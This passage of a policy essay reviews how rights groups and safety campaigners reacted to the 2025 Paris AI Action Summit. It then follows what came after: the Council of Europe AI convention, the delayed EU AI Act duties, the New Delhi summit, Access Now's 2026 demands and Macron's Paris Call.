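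Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom group, was pleased with the line on information integrity, a subject it said was missing from the Seoul declaration. But its *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* criticises the lack of practical steps to regulate the industry. The group wanted developers to be liable for harm to journalism and to get consent before using media outlets' work.

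The table sets out the positions of the main groups.

| Group | Main complaint | What it welcomed | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | Too little room for civil society | Nothing specific | Binding rules, redress for people harmed |
| ARTICLE 19 | Generic language on rights | Nothing specific | Governance based on human rights |
| AlgorithmWatch (Müller and Spielkamp) | Enthusiasm for ever larger models | Current AI | AI within planetary limits |
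| AI Now (Kak and Myers West) | Race logic that favours a few companies | The public-interest aim | A decisive say for workers |
| Future of Life Institute | Vague text, no answer to security threats | The focus on action, before the summit | Decisive action at the next summit |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | No accountability, safety commitments dropped | Current AI and the Coalition | Incentives for safe AI, public alternatives |
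| BEUC | Pressure to deregulate | The rights-based approach, Current AI | Stronger enforcement in the EU |
| Partnership on AI | None stated | The Statement, Current AI, the work pledge | A clear roadmap for later summits |
| Reporters Without Borders | No concrete measures | The line on information integrity | Liability for developers, a law on deepfakes |

### Which harms come first

Rights groups and safety campaigners agreed that the text was weak and that nobody would be held accountable for ignoring it. Amnesty wanted "binding and enforceable" regulation, and Encode, a youth-led group alarmed by the "conspicuous erasure of safety risks", wanted "enforceable commitments". The two camps also overlapped slightly in membership, since the Existential Risk Observatory, whose main concern is human extinction, signed *Within Bounds*.

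The groups disagreed about priorities. The clearest case against the safety camp came from an academic, MacCarthy (2025), who argued in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that existential risks are speculative and have always distracted people from "real and urgent" ones. But his list of real risks includes chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts, and serious cyberattacks, both of which are also on Amodei's list. MacCarthy also wanted government institutes to keep testing advanced models. The remaining dispute is mostly about loss of control, so it is narrower than his title suggests.

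The Paris summit paid less attention to existential risk than Bletchley had, but the evidence is mixed on whether present harms received more attention as a result. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift away from existential threats and thought the Statement reflected common concerns about human rights, sustainability and work. ARTICLE 19 compared Paris unfavourably with Bletchley, where governments had at least stressed the urgency of addressing AI's risks. Transformer, which focuses mostly on catastrophic risk, noted that the Statement offered little on present harms beyond observatories to study them. The summit's focus on investment seems to have displaced both existential risk and present harms.

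Some of the safety camp were equally dismissive of the other side's concerns. Wildeford called the Statement's attention to energy "nonsensical", because one ChatGPT query uses about as much energy as two minutes of YouTube. *Within Bounds* cited a forecast that data centres' total electricity use could double to over 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2026, about as much as Japan uses. Both claims could be true, because many small uses can add up to a lot of electricity. Total electricity use is the better guide to whether a country needs more power stations, although the forecast includes data centres that do not run AI.

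Commentators also disagreed over who should build AI and how much of it. Wildeford welcomed the building of data centres in France instead of China or the United Arab Emirates, and Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead. Kak and Myers West saw this race for the lead in AI as the problem.

### Whether refusing to sign was right

Wildeford was glad that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Statement, and the Future of Life Institute had asked countries not to sign it. The argument for refusing is that a signature lends authority to an empty text and makes it easier for the next host to produce another one. Amnesty, ARTICLE 19, AlgorithmWatch and AI Now criticised the summit without asking governments to reject the Statement. MacCarthy thought the two countries should have signed because doing so would have "cemented the marginalization" of existential risk, which is what the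 safety campaigners feared.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said afterwards that the Statement's weakness "led countries not to sign" (Davies, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). His explanation fits Britain's official reason but not the American position. Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "handwringing about safety", so the United States would probably have liked a text with stronger safety commitments even less.

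It is doubtful that even Britain's refusal to sign put pressure on later hosts. It could have done so only if the government had said what a better text would contain, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had suggested a different motive for refusing when the draft leaked. He thought signing would not be in the new American administration's interests, and that if it declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too.

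## Whether binding rules were within reach, and what followed

Access Now called Paris a missed opportunity, which assumes that the governments there could have agreed to more than they did.

The main reason to doubt that binding rules were within reach is how summit declarations are negotiated. Any government can refuse to sign, so hosts tend to cut whatever an important guest objects to, and the result is close to the least that everyone will accept. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, repeats a report from The Times that the United States had made it a condition that the Statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final Statement imposed no duties on anyone, and the United States and Britain still refused to sign it. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that several other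 countries from the Bletchley process also refused, but he does not name them.

But even if the Americans did set the reported conditions, they don't explain the text very well, because it meets only one of the three. The Statement leaves out existential risk, but Bouverot had already dismissed that as science fiction, so France probably needed no American pressure to omit it. France seems to have resisted the other two conditions, since the Statement mentions the UN General Assembly's resolutions and the Global Digital Compact and has a passage on AI and energy.

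### What the leaked draft shows

The nearly identical draft that Transformer published, dated 30 January, already referred to the UN and the environment and lacked any commitment on human rights. So if American pressure weakened the text, most of the weakening must have happened within ten days of the new administration taking office, or the French drafters anticipated the pressure.

The text of 7 February includes a mapping of AI governance that is missing from both the January draft and the final Statement. Either the drafters added it and took it out again within two weeks, or the Council was working from an older text.

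The organisers seem to have ignored the critics who spoke up after the leak. Some of what those critics wanted would have required very little. One governance expert, whom Transformer did not name, wanted governments only to say that they intended to prepare for the possibility that companies would build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental work) within a few years. The final statement included nothing like this.

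However, the critics had only about a week, and dozens of governments were already clearing the text at home, so the draft may have stayed the same because it was finished. The comparison also can't show what the organisers did with earlier advice, and there is some evidence that they used it. Nick Moës, who ran the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, told Transformer that the energy observatory matched recommendations the nonprofit had made in the consultation before the summit. He called it an "important step forward", while asking for stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to groups. So the organisers were much more open to suggestions in the autumn than in February, at least to one that asked for an observatory.

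France also got around the need for consensus elsewhere at the summit. Nine governments founded the public-interest platform and ten supported the Coalition for Sustainable AI, while the rest stayed out. Willing governments could have signed a stronger text on human rights in the same way, starting by repeating the General Assembly's 2024 request that states stop using AI that violates human rights. That would have answered Access Now's complaint that Paris fell below existing UN standards, though it would not have been binding.

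### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments had already negotiated binding rules on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that join must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions made with AI. The convention does not cover national security or defence.

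The signatures listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* suggest that binding rules were conceivable in February 2025. The United States and Britain, which both refused to sign the Paris Statement, had signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. Canada and Japan signed it on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit closed. By June 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed.

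But a state is not bound until it ratifies, and the American signature came from the Biden administration, whose successor has shown little interest in agreements of this kind. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but its ratification does not count towards the three because it is not a member. A month later, no one else had ratified, and the first binding treaty on AI had not entered into force 21 months after it opened for signature.

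The convention is also weaker on companies than on governments. It applies in full to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For all other private activity, each state must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how, so a company's duties depend on what its government writes into law. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU said it would do so through its AI Act. Ukraine declared that it would take "other appropriate measures", a vague commitment.

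The convention took about five years, counting from the first feasibility work in 2019. The Paris working group on governance met for seven months, and the summit lasted two days. Nobody could have written a treaty in that time, so the convention's history supports patience more than it shows what Paris could have achieved from scratch.

But the signatories could have urged each other to sign and ratify the existing convention instead of writing a new one. The January draft's list of existing initiatives includes the "works" of "the council of Europe" and several other organisations, but not the convention itself. A sentence about ratification would have been ordinary in a declaration, and two of the governments in Paris signed the treaty that same day. Including it might have lost France some signatures, such as China's. But France was evidently willing to lose signatures over things it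 cared about, since it kept the language on the UN and the environment even though that meant losing the Americans.

### What the Paris initiatives delivered

Current AI had the most money of the voluntary initiatives launched in Paris, but by July 2026, 17 months after the launch, it had only just started spending it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*). It had advertised for a chief executive in July 2025 and hired Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser.

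Current AI's funding had barely grown either. Stanciuc puts total commitments at just over the $400 million announced at launch, with about a quarter (€100 million) coming from the French government. How much of the money Current AI had received by then is not public. Its target is still $2.5 billion over five years. With more than a quarter of that time gone, it had commitments for 16 percent of the target. To reach the full amount, it would have to raise about $49 million a month until early 2030.

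Bdeir describes the goal as a "public option" for AI, free to anyone like the web, and its intended users include a farmer in rural India whose language today's models handle badly. This is close to what Access Now hoped for when it welcomed the fund as a way to build geographically inclusive AI. Bdeir also stresses that the backers are "funders", not investors, and so expect no financial return. This only partly answers the worry about independence, because Google DeepMind and Salesforce sell AI themselves and could influence a grant-maker without owning a share of it. It will become clear whether digital-rights groups will get any of the money, as Access Now asked, once there are more grants to look at.

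Current AI seems to have dropped one plan before its launch. Transformer cites a slide deck, obtained by Politico, that listed a "global media trust" among the foundation's flagship projects. The trust would have let news outlets negotiate collectively with AI companies, but it is not among the three areas that Current AI announced in Paris.

The International Energy Agency launched the energy observatory in April 2025, together with a report, *Energy and AI*. The agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projected about 945 by 2030. That is a slower rise than the forecast in *Within Bounds*, which was more than 1,000 by 2026 but also counted cryptocurrency. Better data is useful to both sides of the argument about energy, but the observatory, which was all that Paris had promised, has no power to make companies disclose anything.

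It is much harder to say whether the Coalition for Sustainable AI delivered, because its organisers promised so little and its partners took on no targets. Access Now's phrase "without financial commitment" doesn't quite capture this practical problem with voluntary commitments, since a group with a modest target and no money could at least be held to account.

The signatories kept their clearest joint promise, to help start the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and its scientific panel. The panel now exists, and the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The summit deserves only a little credit, since UN members had already agreed to both in 2024.

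### Europe's binding rules slip too

Access Now argued that voluntary promises are weak, and the obvious alternative is binding law. The EU had more AI law than anyone else, but it spent the 18 months after the summit retreating from some of it.

The retreat from binding rules began the day after the summit, when the European Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. Dropping the proposal did not take away any existing rights.

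The delay to the AI Act matters more. The Act imposes "high-risk" duties, including human oversight, on companies and public bodies that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, policing and migration control. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, with those for AI built into regulated products following a year later. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start. Access Now and dozens of other groups had warned the Commission against such a delay a year earlier.

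The delay also weakens the Council of Europe's convention. In May 2026 the EU named the AI Act as its means of applying the convention to companies, and ten weeks later it postponed a central part of the Act. This broke no obligation, because the convention was not in force. It does show that a government that relies on its own legislation to carry out a treaty can loosen that legislation after signing.

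Laws are still harder to undo than promises. Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance with a blog post. To delay the AI Act, the Commission needed the European Parliament and the member states to pass an amendment in public, and the delayed duties still have a start date. The same amendment also added a binding ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of people, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. The European record supports Access Now's preference for law, though somebody has to keep defending the law after it passes.

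### New Delhi

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, and it again produced a voluntary declaration. Agence France-Presse reported that dozens of countries signed it, including China and, this time, the United States, and that it contained no concrete commitments. That the United States signed a text that imposed no obligations fits the pessimistic account of consensus drafting. But it had refused to sign the Paris declaration, which imposed almost none, so the wording on diversity and the environment, or simply the diplomacy, may have mattered more than the lack of obligations.

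Amnesty International was harsher about the New Delhi summit than it had been about the Paris one. In *Global/India*, Erika Guevara Rosas, Amnesty's senior director of research and campaigns, called the whole summit series "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". Amnesty had documented how automated systems in the state of Telangana shut thousands of people out of welfare, and how police in Hyderabad used facial recognition. Guevara Rosas thought world leaders had ignored this while praising India's technology.

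She also said that strong engagement with civil society was "woefully absent from the start". Access Now's own programme suggests that this goes a bit far, although a place on the official agenda is not the same as influence over the declaration. Access Now organised an official session on AI and cybersecurity with Global Partners Digital, another rights group (Access Now, 2026). The speakers included Denmark's technology ambassador, an OECD analyst and a vice president of the messaging service Signal. The evening before, Access Now had hosted a discussion with the Aapti Institute and AI Now outside the formal agenda, about "what is being left unsaid in official rooms". It was reasonable for Access Now to take part in the summit while criticising it if it expected little from the event.

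### What Access Now asked for in 2026

At the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva on 7 July 2026, Access Now (2026) had a few minutes in a session on human rights. Its policy analyst Franco Giandana Gigena made four points:

- The Dialogue should reflect the views of the global majority alongside those of the leading AI powers, and models should be open enough for those countries to build expertise of their own.
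- Governments should adopt "binding legal standards" and global mechanisms to regulate surveillance technology and AI.
- Developers and users should halt AI tools that facilitate violations of humanitarian law and human rights law, especially in war.
- Global majority regions and "middle powers" should pool their resources.

Access Now's basic complaint had not changed since Paris. In 2025 it had objected to "innovation at all costs", and in Geneva it objected to a handful of companies that put acceleration above everything else. Its demands had become more precise, though. Its only call for binding rules in 2025 had been in the joint op-ed in *Le Monde*. In Geneva it made that call in its own statement and tied it to a particular harm, the surveillance of protesters, journalists and human rights defenders.

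In the third point, Access Now asked for a halt instead of describing one as already agreed. This also corrected, perhaps unintentionally, the press release's mistaken word "prohibit".

The fourth point is the newest. In Paris, Access Now blamed geopolitics for the weak result, but in Geneva it described the geopolitical landscape as an opportunity for countries outside the two AI superpowers to work together. This is a more practical answer to the problem of consensus than anything in the press release, because a group of middle powers could agree on rules without waiting for the United States. Those rules would still have to apply to companies based mostly in the United States and China, and Access Now did not explain how they would. The Geneva statement didn't mention the environment, a large part of Access Now's criticism in 2025, but it was short and the session was about human rights,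 so Access Now probably hadn't lost interest.

In September, Access Now held *From surveillance to governance* (2026), a side event on the same theme at the UN General Assembly in New York.

Other rights advocates were more cautious about treaties. On 2 October 2026, a project run by the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi published an open letter endorsed by 80 organisations and individuals. The summary in the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* does not name them, so it does not show whether Access Now was one of them. The endorsers preferred several overlapping initiatives to "a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator". Access Now could consistently accept that, since binding standards on surveillance could be one of those initiatives. But the endorsers mostly ask companies to follow existing voluntary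 principles, including the Global Network Initiative's own, which is a softer demand than Access Now made in Geneva.

The letter also treats catastrophic risk differently from the *Le Monde* op-ed, whose signatories had called existential risk a distraction. The 2026 endorsers welcomed the warnings from AI companies' leaders and employees, and asked that these "reinforce, rather than displace" concern about discrimination, data workers, surveillance and the environment. This position is better because it doesn't require showing that the future dangers are unreal.

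### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron returned to AI safety, which his summit had pushed aside, with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

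With six governments instead of 58, France got more specific promises than anything in the 2025 Statement, which supports the idea that a smaller group could have gone further in Paris. The promises were still voluntary, and they mostly address the safety campaigners' complaints rather than Access Now's. After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued that governments should handle security risks separately from inclusion and social harms, partly because a narrower agenda would make American support easier to win. Macron's Call is slight evidence against that advice, because it was narrow in this way and the United States still did not join.
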